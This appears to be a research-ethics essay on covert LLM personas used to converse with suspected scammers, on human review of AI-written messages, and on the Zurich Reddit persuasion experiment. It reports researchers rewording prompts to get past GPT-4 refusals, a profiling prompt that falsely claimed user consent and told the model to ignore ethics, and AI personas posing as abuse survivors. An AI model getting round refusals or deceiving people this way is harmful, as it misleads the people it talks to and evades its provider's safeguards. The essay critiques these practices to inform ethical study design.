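**Rights and welfare.** Emory University's *Waiver of Consent* asks boards to consider whether subjects would generally object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose. Scammers would, and if any objection were enough to rule out a waiver, no scam study could pass. A board therefore has to judge whether the objection deserves respect. A complaint that the study will make stealing harder doesn't deserve it, but a complaint about being led to believe for three weeks that one had a friend does. Boards also can't waive some legal rights. In several US states, for example, recording a private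 phone call without everyone's consent can be a crime, which matters for studies that use voice.

The words "whenever appropriate" allow researchers not to inform participants afterwards in some cases. A review board should still ask for a reason, and the reason for not telling a scammer may not apply to the widower.

A scam study can meet these conditions, but minimal risk is the one most likely to defeat it.

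### What the CHATTERBOX board decided

Spokoyny and colleagues first addressed the risk to people who weren't scammers. They argued that contact with such people would be rare and the risk minimal, because the system never wrote first and never tried to revive a conversation that the other person had dropped. A human approved the first ten interactions with each counterpart and ended any conversation that didn't clearly look like a scam. The researchers also removed contact details from the transcripts.

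They then acknowledged that the scammers had not consented and that the study deceived them, but argued that the public interest in understanding the scams strongly favoured going ahead. They asked their board for a waiver of consent and approval to use deception. The board granted both and concluded that, given the study's design and controls, the risk to subjects was minimal.

This decision seems reasonable for willing scammers and for most people who write by mistake. However, the researchers give no estimate to support the word "rare". The ethics statement also leaves out forced workers, so readers can't tell whether the board considered them.

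The decision applies to a system with those controls, so another team can't cite it to support a system that writes first or sends its opening messages without approval. The same limit applies to later versions of CHATTERBOX. Spokoyny and colleagues expect to reduce the manual work per conversation as they gain experience, but under the Common Rule researchers must normally get a board's approval before making such a change.

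### Does it help to collect no identifying data?

Yao and colleagues also obtained approval from their board, and a law professor advised them throughout. In explaining why they didn't notify the sellers, they write that they collected no personally identifiable information. (The printed sentence says that they "do need" to notify participants, but the argument only makes sense if a "not" is missing.)

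Under section 46.102 of the Common Rule, a living person becomes a human subject if a researcher obtains identifiable private information about them, or obtains information through interaction with them and then uses or analyses it. Interaction includes communication, and information obtained through it doesn't need to include a name or any other identifier. LURE's reviewers approved every message before it was sent, which weakens the objection that the language model, rather than a researcher, communicated with the person.

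A better argument for their position is that LURE's conversations could count as interviews. The rule can exempt research that consists only of surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour, if the researchers record nothing that readily identifies the subjects. But that reading seems strained, because people normally know when they are being interviewed. The rule's exemption for harmless behavioural experiments also excludes deception unless the subject has agreed beforehand to be misled. It would be odd if researchers could avoid that limit by calling an undercover conversation an interview.

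The factual claim is doubtful too. LURE logged the Telegram user IDs of the accounts it might contact, and 30 sellers disclosed payment methods, some through QR codes. The researchers say that they anonymised the data and deleted it after the experiment. These steps are good protection, but the study still collected personal data.

Records from covert research can endanger the people they identify. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys acted as a lookout in public toilets where men met for sex, noted their car registration numbers, and later interviewed many of them at home under a false pretext. Sex between men was then a crime in most of the United States, so a leaked list could have ruined them. Deleting identifiers greatly reduces that kind of danger, but it doesn't serve the purpose of notification, which is to tell people that researchers deceived them.

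Yao and colleagues may still have been right not to notify the sellers. A message revealing the study might have provoked retaliation or warned other sellers while the study was still running. The researchers would have needed to explain that reason to their review board.

### Who escapes review

The Common Rule applies to research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Many universities also review their other research on people, but a private company that pays for its own scambaiting is usually not required to have it reviewed.

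| Who runs or studies the conversations | Does the Common Rule require ethics review? |
| --- | --- |
| University team with federal funding | Yes, for undercover conversations of this kind |
| University team without federal funding | Not usually, though the university may require it |
| Company using its own money | Not usually |
| Police, solely for a criminal investigation | No; the rule doesn't treat this as research |
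| Federally funded academics who only analyse a company's data | It depends on whether they can readily identify the people in it |

Academics who receive a company's data have not talked to the people in it, so those people become their subjects only if the information is private and identifiable. Even then, the research can be exempt if the academics record the information without identifiers, don't contact the people and don't try to re-identify them.

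The database that Siadati and colleagues obtained included email addresses, but a scammer's address may not reveal who uses it, so a board might well have found their analysis exempt. Their ethics passage doesn't mention a board, but they didn't necessarily break a rule. But even a board that reviewed the analysis would not have had to judge whether the company should have held the conversations.

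The timing of the academics' involvement also matters. If they help choose whom a system contacts or what it writes, they are taking part in the interaction and can't treat the results as somebody else's data. A board should ask when and how they became involved before accepting that a project only uses existing records.

### What security conferences require

Conferences can catch some of the studies that ethics boards miss, and an incident in 2021 made this check more urgent. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux to see whether they would notice. The university's board had decided that this was not human-subjects research, but the volunteers felt that the researchers had experimented on them. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

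That conference asks authors of work that could involve human subjects to disclose whether an ethics board approved the work or waived review. This includes work that uses data derived from people, even if the data is anonymous. Authors must also explain how they protected those affected, and the organisers can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX Security, another leading conference, has required every submission to discuss ethics since 2025. Its guidelines encourage authors to consider each group the work could affect, much as Spokoyny and colleagues begin with their stakeholders.

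These rules are useful because they apply to academics who analyse company data. But reviewers see a paper only after the conversations have ended, and a company that never submits a paper can ignore the rules.

### Laws on disclosing AI

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

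A persona that hides that it is an AI would break this rule unless an exception applied. University researchers have a good exception, because the Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), for example, researchers testing whether people can tell a speaking AI system from a human don't have to disclose the AI. The guidelines are not binding, and research ethics and data protection law still apply to excluded research.

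The word "solely" could limit the research exclusion. A team that studies scammers and also runs its system as a service for banks has a second purpose, so the duty to disclose would apply to that use. A company testing a product on real people can't rely on the Act's separate exclusion for development before launch, because that exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

There is also an exception for systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime. The Commission gives undercover AI agents as an example, but describes the exception as covering public authorities, so a private scambaiting company may not qualify.

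The Commission says that disclosure is unnecessary for AI-written messages that humans have properly reviewed and sent as the "main interlocutors", but that the mere possibility of human review is not enough. The disclosure rule might therefore not apply to a system with pre-send review, if the reviewer really is conducting the conversation. It probably would apply to one with checkpoint review, since that system sends many messages on its own.

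The Act can apply to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, though the Commission says incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself. The Act is therefore unlikely to cover a U.S. team that writes only to scammers in Myanmar, but it may cover one that selects German phone numbers.

Synthetic selfies could expose a persona even when the researchers have no duty to disclose it. Providers of image generators must now mark their output in a machine-readable way, and a suspicious counterpart may be able to detect the mark. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

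U.S. state laws are narrower. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a commercial sale or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated, so pre-send review may also affect whether this law applies. Utah requires businesses to disclose generative AI when a consumer clearly asks about it, and a 2025 law in Maine covers chatbots that could mislead consumers in trade. Carol isn't selling anything, so these laws seem unlikely to apply to her. A system that advertises imaginary goods, as Park and colleagues did, would come closer to being covered.

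### Platform terms

A study can be legal and still break the rules of the service it uses. WhatsApp's terms, for example, restrict impersonation, automated messaging and non-personal use. An ethics board can't give permission on WhatsApp's behalf. When researchers at the University of Zurich planned to post covert AI comments on Reddit, their ethics committee advised them to comply fully with the platform's rules.

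A platform's ban on automated messages to strangers protects the same innocent people the board is worried about, so researchers need a strong reason to break it. A rule that mainly protects the company's revenue matters less. The simplest solution is to ask the platform for permission, since it also wants to get rid of scammers. Permission would also make the platform less likely to close the accounts halfway through the study.

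Model providers have rules as well. Yao and colleagues replaced sensitive phrases before passing messages to GPT-4, for example by changing "nude chat" to "chat", to make refusals less likely. When it refused, they softened the prompt and tried up to three times. They say this respected the model's limits, but the substitutions hid what the conversation was about. A researcher with a legitimate reason could ask the provider for access or use an open model.

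### Entrapment

Entrapment, in the legal sense, usually means that a state agent induces someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. Academics working on their own are not state agents, so a scammer could rarely use entrapment as a defence unless the police direct the study. Private stings can also cause problems in court. Purshouse (2020), in *‘Paedophile Hunters’, Criminal Procedure, and Fundamental Human Rights*, warns that intrusive methods used by private citizens may threaten suspects' procedural rights and undermine the criminal justice system.

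It is wrong for researchers, whoever employs them, to tempt a person into an offence and then treat it as a discovery. Yao and colleagues say they did not aim to entrap anyone, and asking an advertiser for a price seems consistent with that.

CHATTERBOX's design leaves more room for doubt. Spokoyny and colleagues suggest that a persona could mention a neighbour who paid for a pool with cryptocurrency profits, and add, "I wish I knew how to do that." An experienced scammer doesn't need this encouragement, but if Carol says it to the widower, he may mention his nephew's investments to be helpful, and a reviewer may then mistake him for a scammer.

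A persona can avoid most of this by letting the counterpart mention money first. It can then ask questions, but it shouldn't offer a larger reward or return to the subject after the counterpart has dropped it. When researchers want to test how scammers respond to an opportunity, they should not count the response as proof that the person was a scammer.

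## Deciding whom the system may contact and when it must stop

LURE's persona wrote first, to people who had advertised a service, while CHATTERBOX's personas waited for strangers to write. Writing first lets researchers weigh the evidence about a person before deceiving them, but it intrudes on someone who has had no dealings with the system. If the persona waits, the other person chooses whether to make contact, but researchers then have to deceive them for a while to find out who they are.

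### Whom LURE wrote to

Yao and colleagues started with Telegram bots that work like search engines. They entered phrases such as "nude chat" and synonyms generated by a language model, then followed the resulting links from group to group. They collected the latest 1,000 messages and the pinned posts from each group and used ChatGPT to assess whether the group was likely to be offering adult chat for hire. Human annotators settled the borderline cases, including those where ChatGPT returned a refusal.

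This filter looked for sex work, not fraud. In the researchers' example, an advertisement promises consensual interactions in a "safe and respectful space", and the model classifies this wording as typical of paid adult services. That classification was probably right, but a careful, honest seller would use the same words, so the filter would pick out that seller too.

The search covered 98 groups and channels and found 120 accounts that had posted matching messages. LURE wrote to all of them, usually opening with "Hi, how much do your services cost?" It was sensible not to name a service, because someone who sold nothing could ask what the question meant. If the seller replied, GPT-4 took over as a casual customer and steered the conversation towards a sale. The conversation ended when the seller gave a way to pay or stopped replying.

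Yao and colleagues counted 53 of the 120 as active providers of illicit services. Thirty of them disclosed a way to pay, 8 broke off early and 15 never replied. The disclosed payment methods were mostly Alipay, WeChat and USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the U.S. dollar. Prices in 41 conversations ranged from 100 to 680 yuan, but only 38 providers replied, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

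They also don't say how many of the other 67 account holders answered or whether any were puzzled or offended, both of which an ethics board would want to know.

### What would show that a seller is a criminal

Yao and colleagues call the sellers cybercriminals and describe their trade as "illicit video chat scams". Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the sellers offered sexual video chat for money. The researchers reasonably treat payment details as proof that a seller intends a transaction, but honest businesses give out payment details too.

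A seller cheats a customer by taking the money and not providing the call. LURE never paid, for good ethical reasons, so the study could not observe what sellers did after payment. LURE also took part in no video calls, so the study could not observe sextortion, in which a criminal records a sexual video call and threatens to publish it. The researchers cite more than 13,000 reports of sextortion against minors and at least 20 suicides to show how serious chat-based crime can be. However convincing the model was, this design could not distinguish an honest seller from a thief or a blackmailer.

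Researchers could have looked for other evidence without paying. They could have searched for customer complaints or asked a payment company whether anyone had reported the account for fraud. A threat or a demand for money after the persona declined to buy would also have been strong evidence.

Photographs could also help. Pitumpe and Rahmati checked 25 profile pictures that job scammers used on Telegram. A detector flagged three as AI-generated, and the researchers traced the others to legitimate social media profiles. If a seller's picture belongs to an unconnected person, the seller is probably lying about who will appear on the call. But uploading an intimate picture to a search service exposes the person in it again.

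Selling the service may itself be a crime where the seller lives, though that would not make it a scam. If it is a crime, researchers could call the sale illegal, as long as they name the law and have some reason to think it applies. The prices in yuan and the Chinese payment apps suggest that Chinese law may be the relevant one.

The most suspicious thing LURE found was an app called "Mugua Video", which one seller told the persona to download. It looked like a streaming service but offered adult shows and gambling. It also rewarded users for recruiting others, a structure the researchers compare to a pyramid scheme. They examined its code and found no direct evidence that it secretly installed other software. These findings are useful evidence about the people who run the app, but they show little about the seller who passed on the link and nothing about the other 52 sellers.

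"Seller" is the accurate word for an account's owner until researchers have evidence that the owner committed fraud. Using this word also makes a platform or police force that receives the data less likely to treat everyone in it as a scammer.

### How passive was CHATTERBOX?

Spokoyny and colleagues set up accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky for 37 personas aged from their thirties to their seventies. Between 7 July and 25 August 2025, 4,725 accounts contacted the personas, and the team conversed with 568 of them. For each new sender, a reviewer saw the opening message, the username and a small profile picture, and chose "Ignore" or "Interact". If the reviewer chose "Interact", the sender received a stock greeting such as "Hi, nice to meet you", and the language model joined the conversation later.

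The researchers describe all 4,725 as scammer accounts, although they never conversed with 88% of them. They don't explain why a reviewer chose one sender over another. Half of the 568 they did converse with had 18 followers or fewer, and half had accounts less than 60 days old. These figures are consistent with disposable scam accounts, but also with people who had just joined. A tenth of the accounts were more than two years old.

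One of the team's design goals was to attract scammers "completely passively", without any outreach, but the accounts were not entirely passive. Each time the system checked an account for new messages, it had a small chance, for example 15%, of also liking or reposting popular content, following an account the platform suggested, or joining a group on Truth Social. When somebody followed a persona, the persona followed back so that the person could send it a direct message.

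Suppose Carol's account follows a new Bluesky user, who writes to say thank you. This counts as inbound contact because he wrote first, but he wouldn't have written if Carol hadn't followed him. His message will also look suspicious, because in the researchers' example of a scam, the counterpart opens with "Your posts are interesting! Hahaha, following you!"

CHATTERBOX's personas sought attention on these networks but did not start conversations. This is much less intrusive than messaging strangers, and it seems acceptable for a study of this kind. But seeking attention weakens the argument that innocent people will rarely write to the system. The team could test this by recording whether a persona had followed, liked or reposted each sender beforehand, then comparing the share of innocent senders in each group. If following people attracts more innocent senders, the personas could stop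 doing it.

The system did write first on WhatsApp. In 254 conversations, the counterpart moved there from one of the social networks. The persona asked for the counterpart's number and, once a reviewer had approved the move, sent a message introducing itself. If the counterpart had mistyped a digit, the message went to a stranger, and the reviewer could not tell. If one number in a hundred had been wrong, the system would have messaged two or three strangers.

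The team chose this arrangement because the personas shared eight WhatsApp accounts, so an incoming message wouldn't have shown which persona it was for. Asking the counterpart to write first and mention a code word would solve the problem, though the request might sound odd. A separate number for each persona would work better but cost more.

### Telling scammers from people who wrote by mistake

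By the time CHATTERBOX's reviewers had approved the first ten interactions with a counterpart, they had usually seen little sign of a scam. One such sign, a mention of another messaging app, first appeared at a median of 11 messages according to one passage of the paper and 24 according to another. In many conversations, the reviewer could judge only from a new profile and a friendly manner, which the widower who mistyped Carol's number also has, though he is not a scammer.

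Many conversations never produced clearer evidence of a scam. Of those with at least ten turns, only 16.9% contained a payment account, a web link or another concrete detail of how a scam might work. For conversations that moved to WhatsApp, the figure was 36.9%. The other counterparts may still have been scammers, since scammers take their time and some give up. But in most of these conversations, they were labelled scammers based on somebody's judgement of small talk.

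Ariana Mirian gave a more confident account at the BSides Las Vegas hacker conference in August 2026, describing what appears to be the same system or its successor. Mirian founded the company BeeSafe AI with Spokoyny and Nikolai Vogler, another CHATTERBOX researcher. According to SC Media's *Talk to the LLM*, Mirian's team had tracked more than 1,000 conversations. Mirian said that after about ten exchanges it becomes fairly clear who is a scammer and who wrote to the wrong person, and that the system drops the people who made a mistake, which "yields only scammers."

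This method probably filters out most people who write by mistake. Someone who wanted to ask about a sick dog will usually leave once Carol explains that she is not the vet. The people still writing after ten exchanges are scammers and people who enjoy talking to Carol. Some innocent people may enjoy these conversations a great deal because the designers made the personas lonely and trusting.

The claim also has commercial value. The company markets its information about scammers to banks as "ground truth" in *BeeSafe AI*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Mirian may still be right, but someone outside the company needs to check a claim to have excluded every innocent person.

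In Spokoyny and colleagues' study, reviewers could press a "Halt" button to permanently close a conversation that was not a scam, had run its course or had achieved its purpose. The researchers don't report how often reviewers used it for each reason. A count of the conversations halted because they were not scams would have given a minimum number of innocent people the system had deceived.

Better evidence is sometimes available before the conversation starts. Some scammers wrote to several CHATTERBOX personas, whereas someone who mistypes an address would reach only one. An account that sends the same greeting to five personas is probably sending it to many other people too, so reviewers could give priority to such accounts. They could also decide again at around 30 messages, and continue only if the counterpart had done something on a written list, which should include acts such as proposing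 an investment but not friendliness.

### Writing to people whom others have reported

Researchers can also write first to someone a member of the public has reported. Pitumpe and Rahmati took 6,874 of their 7,028 phone numbers from public reporting sites and the rest from colleagues and volunteers. Their personas answered job offers that scammers had sent to other people. The scammers who replied didn't seem to notice that they had never written to the persona's number.

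A report of a fake job offer is better evidence of fraud than an advertisement for video chat. But the report identifies a phone number, and the number's owner may not have sent the message. About one in ten of the numbers in this study (692) were landlines. Some landlines can send texts, but more likely, many of these scammers displayed a false number or the people reporting them mistyped it. The same errors would affect mobile numbers, and the persona's message would then reach an innocent owner.

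About 3,200 of the numbers could apparently receive a message but never answered. Pitumpe and Rahmati suggest that these numbers may no longer have been in use. Some may instead belong to people who ignored a strange text.

The older a report is, the more likely the system is to contact the wrong person. In the company-run email system that Siadati and colleagues evaluated, about half of the 1,170 addresses that never replied were already inactive. Emailing an inactive address harms nobody, but phone companies give old numbers to new customers, so a text could reach someone uninvolved. Researchers should set a maximum age for reports and, where they can, require two independent reports before contacting anyone. The opening message should also mention the job offer, so that an innocent person can immediately say that they never made one.

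### Choosing who writes first

| | LURE | CHATTERBOX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote first | The persona | The counterpart, except after a move to WhatsApp |
| Evidence before the conversation | An advertisement | An opening message and a profile |
| Scale | Wrote to 120 accounts | Conversed with 568 of the 4,725 accounts that made contact |
| Typical length | Median of 3 rounds | Average of 44 messages over about 8 days, excluding the shortest conversations |
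| When the conversation was complete | When the seller gave a way to pay | No fixed point |
| What remained uncertain | Whether the seller cheated customers | Whether a friendly counterpart was a scammer |

For long scams that begin with friendship, it is better to let the other person write first. That person at least wanted a conversation, and CHATTERBOX received far more offers than it could accept, so its researchers had no need to approach anyone. Writing first and keeping the person talking for weeks would be the hardest design to defend, because an innocent person put on the researchers' list by mistake could spend weeks in a false friendship.

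LURE had to make the first contact because its sellers advertise and let customers come to them. Their advertisements invite a few questions about the service, but not about the seller's life or colleagues.

### Limits to fix in advance

Researchers should write down the system's limits before it sends any messages, because they can always find a reason to send one more when a conversation is promising. Neither LURE nor CHATTERBOX describes a complete set of limits.

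**A persona should not match a real person.** CHATTERBOX made its personas' selfies by replacing the faces in real photographs with synthetic ones, then checking by eye that the results did not resemble real people. No reviewer can rule out every resemblance. The original backgrounds also remained, so the person who took a photograph might recognise their own home.

The sample persona that Pitumpe and Rahmati publish carries more risk because it includes a complete Social Security number and an email address at a public provider. The U.S. government has issued hundreds of millions of these numbers, so an invented one may belong to a real person, and a scammer could try to use it. Researchers can choose numbers from ranges that the government never assigns and create email addresses on a domain they own. A short exchange like LURE's requires almost no biographical detail.

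**No purchases.** Yao and colleagues adopted this rule. When asked for money, CHATTERBOX's persona was to make excuses, such as a forgotten password, and elicit another payment method. But a promise to buy can cause harm even without a payment. In one LURE conversation, a seller sent a picture of a woman and the persona replied, "This looks good, I'll go with this one." Someone may then have told her to get ready for a customer who never came. The rule should therefore also forbid agreeing to buy.

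It should also cover accepting money. To win their victims' trust, job scammers often pay them $3 to $15 for the first tasks, and that money may have come from an earlier victim.

The research team should not install apps during a conversation. In the 28-day conversation that Spokoyny and colleagues describe, the counterpart pressed the persona to install a fake trading app, and the team ended the conversation without installing it. Yao and colleagues did examine the code of the Mugua Video app. Such analysis is reasonable if researchers use an isolated device and treat the analysis as a separate study.

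A ban on apps can fail to cover websites that do much the same thing. Pitumpe and Rahmati's system registered accounts on scam sites. Registering gives the operators the persona's details and may encourage them to expect a deposit. Some job scammers also ask people to like YouTube videos, and a persona that did so would help mislead real viewers. The limit should therefore list the actions the system may take online.

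**No renewed contact after silence.** Both teams stopped messaging when the counterpart stopped replying. CHATTERBOX's instructions nevertheless told the model to re-engage a counterpart whose attention was fading. The model could not message someone who had stopped replying, but each of its replies could make the conversation harder to leave. This does little harm to a scammer, but the widower might otherwise have lost interest and left, so researchers should remove such instructions.

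The stopping rule also has to apply across all 37 personas. If a reviewer ends contact with someone and a second persona answers them the next day, the study is still contacting them. A shared list of closed contacts would prevent this, except when a person returns under another name.

LURE's team had a rule to end a conversation if the seller showed signs of discomfort, but doesn't say how often it did so. Eight sellers broke off early. The researchers suspect that these sellers had recognised a bot, but none said so, and some may just have been uncomfortable. The team also worked around some of the model's refusals, and so relied more on the human reviewers to protect sellers.

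The rule is harder to apply in long scams, because distress is often part of the scammer's story. One of CHATTERBOX's counterparts described a wife who had died in childbirth, and 68% of conversations contained appeals to trust or kindness. Stopping every sad conversation would end much of the study. Reviewers can instead look for distress about the conversation itself, for example when a counterpart says that the persona's questions upset them or that they have become attached to the persona.

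The normal conversation should always stop if the counterpart seems to be a child or says that someone is holding them captive. Neither team describes what a reviewer should do in these cases. Going silent could abandon a person who needs help, and a clumsy offer of help could get a captive punished. The researchers should agree on a response with a child-protection or anti-trafficking organisation before the study starts.

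While a human approved every interaction, CHATTERBOX's team had a rule to end a conversation when in doubt. Asking a few more questions to settle the doubt prolongs the deception of the people most likely to be innocent. It is safer to let any one reviewer stop a conversation and to require two to continue a doubtful one. Doubt can also arise later, for instance when a counterpart has talked for weeks without mentioning money, so the rule should apply for the whole conversation.

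A study should set a maximum conversation length. CHATTERBOX's longest conversation lasted 46 days of a seven-week deployment. A limit of 75 messages would have spared some people a long deception, but would have lost nearly half of the conversations in which a cryptocurrency address appeared. A reasonable compromise is to stop at 75 messages unless the counterpart has already tried to get money or proposed an investment. The system should also stop once it has the information the study needs, as LURE did when a seller gave a way to pay.

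Few scammers seem troubled when a persona goes silent. After Pitumpe and Rahmati's personas obtained a cryptocurrency address and stopped writing, about 89% of the scammers sent nothing more after the first day, and around 1% were still writing after 20 days. Someone who thought they had made a friend may take the silence much harder. If a reviewer thinks the counterpart may be innocent, the persona should say a brief, kind goodbye and make clear that it won't write again.

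## Reviewing messages before they are sent

A rule that ends a conversation when the other person seems to be a child works only if someone notices the signs, such as a mention of homework. In pre-send review, a human reads every AI-written message before it is sent. In checkpoint review, a human approves messages only at fixed intervals or when a risky event occurs, and the system sends the rest without approval.

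### From draft to sent message

Suppose the stranger tells Carol that his mother is in hospital and that he can't sleep. With pre-send review, Carol's answer goes through six steps:

1. The model drafts a reply from Carol's biography and the conversation so far.
2. A reviewer reads the draft, with enough of the conversation to understand it, and compares it with written criteria.
3. The reviewer approves the draft, edits it, asks for another or ends the conversation.
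4. The system holds the approved message for a random interval, because a retired secretary doesn't answer every text within four seconds.
5. The system checks whether the stranger has written again, and sends the message if he hasn't.
6. The system logs the original draft, the text it sent, who approved it, when, and the reason for any change.

It is easy to forget to check for new messages before sending an approved one. A message in which Carol cheerfully hopes the stranger's mother will be home by Friday may be fine when the reviewer approves it, but it becomes cruel if the stranger writes during the delay that his mother has died.

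"Not harmful" is too vague to serve as a criterion, since two reviewers will read it differently. It's better to ask questions that someone can answer from the text:

- Does the draft insult, threaten or humiliate the counterpart?
- Does it contain a real person's name, address or number, or reveal anything about the research team?
- Does it promise a purchase, a payment or a meeting?
- Does it claim abuse, illness or bereavement in order to win sympathy?
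- Does it invite the counterpart to propose an investment?
- Does the counterpart's last message suggest a child, a captive or someone who has become attached to the persona?

Some of these criteria will block messages the researchers want to send. A team that keeps overruling one of them should take the problem back to its ethics board.

Reviewers in CHATTERBOX could read the whole conversation, including any pictures, then choose among several ranked drafts, ask for new ones, edit a draft or write their own. Ranked drafts save time, but they encourage reviewers to look for the best reply when the right decision may be to send none of them.

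The system also discarded information that might have helped. Spokoyny and colleagues found that the models sometimes wrote a usable reply and then added a comment on whether the message was appropriate. They understandably treated this as an error, since sending such a comment to a scammer would have exposed the persona, and they forced the output into a fixed format that discouraged these additions. A separate field visible only to the reviewer would have kept the comments out of the messages while preserving the warning.

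### How much the reviewers read

Yao and colleagues limited LURE to just over 50 conversations so that reviewers could read every draft thoroughly. The conversations were also short, which kept the reading manageable. Sellers replied in 38 of the 53 conversations analysed, and none of these seems to have gone beyond five rounds, so they contained at most about 190 model-written replies.

A human had to approve ten interactions before CHATTERBOX's reviewers could switch a conversation to automatic replies. The system then sent the model's messages without approval, but it stopped for a human after every ten further messages from the counterpart and whenever the counterpart asked for a selfie or a change of platform.

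Spokoyny and colleagues don't define an interaction, so it is unclear how much of a conversation this review covers. The personas wrote about a third of all messages, or roughly 15 in an average conversation of 44. If an interaction is one message from the persona, humans approved at least ten of those 15. If it is a message from either side, automatic replies could begin after the persona had sent three or four messages.

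Under either definition, most messages in longer conversations could be sent without a human reading them first. The persona wrote about 160 messages in the longest conversation, nearly as many as the maximum for LURE's 38 conversations combined. Ten messages from a counterpart correspond to about five from the persona, so at the minimum level of review permitted, a human would have approved only about one in five of the persona's messages after the opening stage, and the system could have sent well over a hundred without approval.

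Checkpoints can also come too late. Counterparts took two to three days on average to send ten messages, so if a girl mentions on Monday that she is sixteen, the model may keep answering her as Carol until Wednesday.

The early stops don't help her because they rely on simple text matching, looking for strings of digits that resemble a phone number and words associated with selfies. Spokoyny and colleagues added these confirmations because the models handled such actions unreliably and sometimes attempted them even when the researchers had disabled the function. The confirmations prevent serious mistakes by the system, but nothing comparable stops the conversation when a counterpart mentions school, a locked dormitory or suicide.

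A second model could check every incoming message for signs of this kind and pause the conversation whenever the result was uncertain. A reviewer could dismiss a false alarm at a glance, so the team could make the filter very sensitive. The team would still need to test it on invented messages written as if by children and captives, who may not use the obvious words.

Checkpoint review has one advantage over reading messages one at a time. A reviewer who reads twenty messages in a row may notice that Carol has gradually become the stranger's closest friend, which is hard to see from any single message. Reviewers who check each message before it is sent could notice the same change by rereading the whole conversation at intervals.

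In an exchange as short as LURE's, researchers have little excuse for not reading every message before it is sent. In a conversation that lasts weeks, reviewing only at checkpoints seems acceptable once the counterpart has proposed an investment or asked for money, but ten friendly interactions alone don't justify it.

### What the text of a message can't show

A message can also be harmful because of facts that aren't in it. Carol writes that she would love to invest but has to wait for her pension. The draft is polite, reveals nothing and sounds like her. But if the person reading it is a forced worker who is behind on a target, the delay may contribute to a punishment, and the reviewer can't learn that from the draft.

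Review criteria can be too narrow to catch even problems that are visible in a message. Yao and colleagues say their review was meant to prevent insults, offensive material and the exposure of sensitive information. When LURE's persona chose a woman from a seller's picture, its reply promised to buy, but it contained no insult and disclosed no sensitive information. If the team followed its own procedure, a reviewer read that message and approved it.

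Reviewers also need to check material that was left out of the model's input. CHATTERBOX converted videos to text by describing only the first frame. If a video opens on a plate of noodles and ends with somebody crying, the model will draft a compliment about the food because the description doesn't mention the crying. A reviewer could watch the video, but may not if they have forty drafts to approve.

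Many of a system's actions aren't messages. CHATTERBOX's accounts liked and reposted content automatically, and Pitumpe and Rahmati's system registered on scam sites. A team that promises its ethics board that it will review every message should say whether the review also covers follows, registrations and forms.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known case in which humans reviewed every message and the experiment still caused an outcry took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post 1,783 comments there to measure how persuasive AI-written arguments are when readers believe a person wrote them. The researchers did not ask users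 for consent or tell the moderators beforehand, and the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

Many of the comments relied on invented personal histories. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape whom a 22-year-old woman had targeted when he was 15, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a separate model first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their posting history. The commenting model then tailored its argument to that profile. The comments earned more than a hundred deltas.

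In April 2024 the university's ethics committee considered a project of four studies and told the researchers that the one on online forums was exceptionally challenging. It advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't legally binding, and the university left responsibility for the project with the researchers. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers first proposed arguments based on values, then changed to personalised arguments without returning to the committee.

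The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and, in late April, told their members in the post *META: Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). Many users were angry, as were specialists in internet research ethics. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

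The university formally warned the principal investigator. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. It also judged that the project had produced important insights and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish.

The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They argued that anyone could already use these models to manipulate elections or spread hatred, so society needed to know how persuasive they were. In a draft of their results, they reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline. They said they had manually reviewed each comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

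The research question was a good one, and there is a real risk that strangers will use such models for propaganda. These are reasons to study persuasion in general, but they don't show that a model had to pose as a rape survivor, or that the readers had to be people who had come to a forum to talk to other people.

### Why the reviewers approved comments that others condemned

The reviewers probably asked whether each comment would hurt the person who read it. The survivor's comment could pass that test because it was personal, on topic and free of abuse, and most readers would have thought it brave if a real survivor had written it. The problem was that it was false, as the reviewers knew, but false identities were part of the study's design, so they could hardly reject a comment for that reason.

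The study's registered plan required reviewers to discard any comment that was ethically problematic or that openly said an AI had written it. Discarding the openly artificial comments protected the experiment, but it also kept from users the only comments that were honest about whether they were talking to a person.

Reviewing each comment separately also missed much of the harm, which came from the comments' combined effect. Members of a forum can tolerate one invented anecdote, but after 1,783 AI-written comments, they may be suspicious of a real survivor who tells a story there.

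Other decisions were not visible in the comments under review. The instructions to the model that profiled users falsely stated that those users had given informed consent, and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. A reviewer who checked only the text to be posted on Reddit would not have seen these instructions.

Review criteria that banned claims of abuse, illness or minority identity would have been easy to apply and would have removed the comments that caused the most anger. The remaining comments would still have gone to people who hadn't agreed to take part, on a forum that had forbidden such comments. The researchers and their institution were responsible for that decision, which came before any comments were written.

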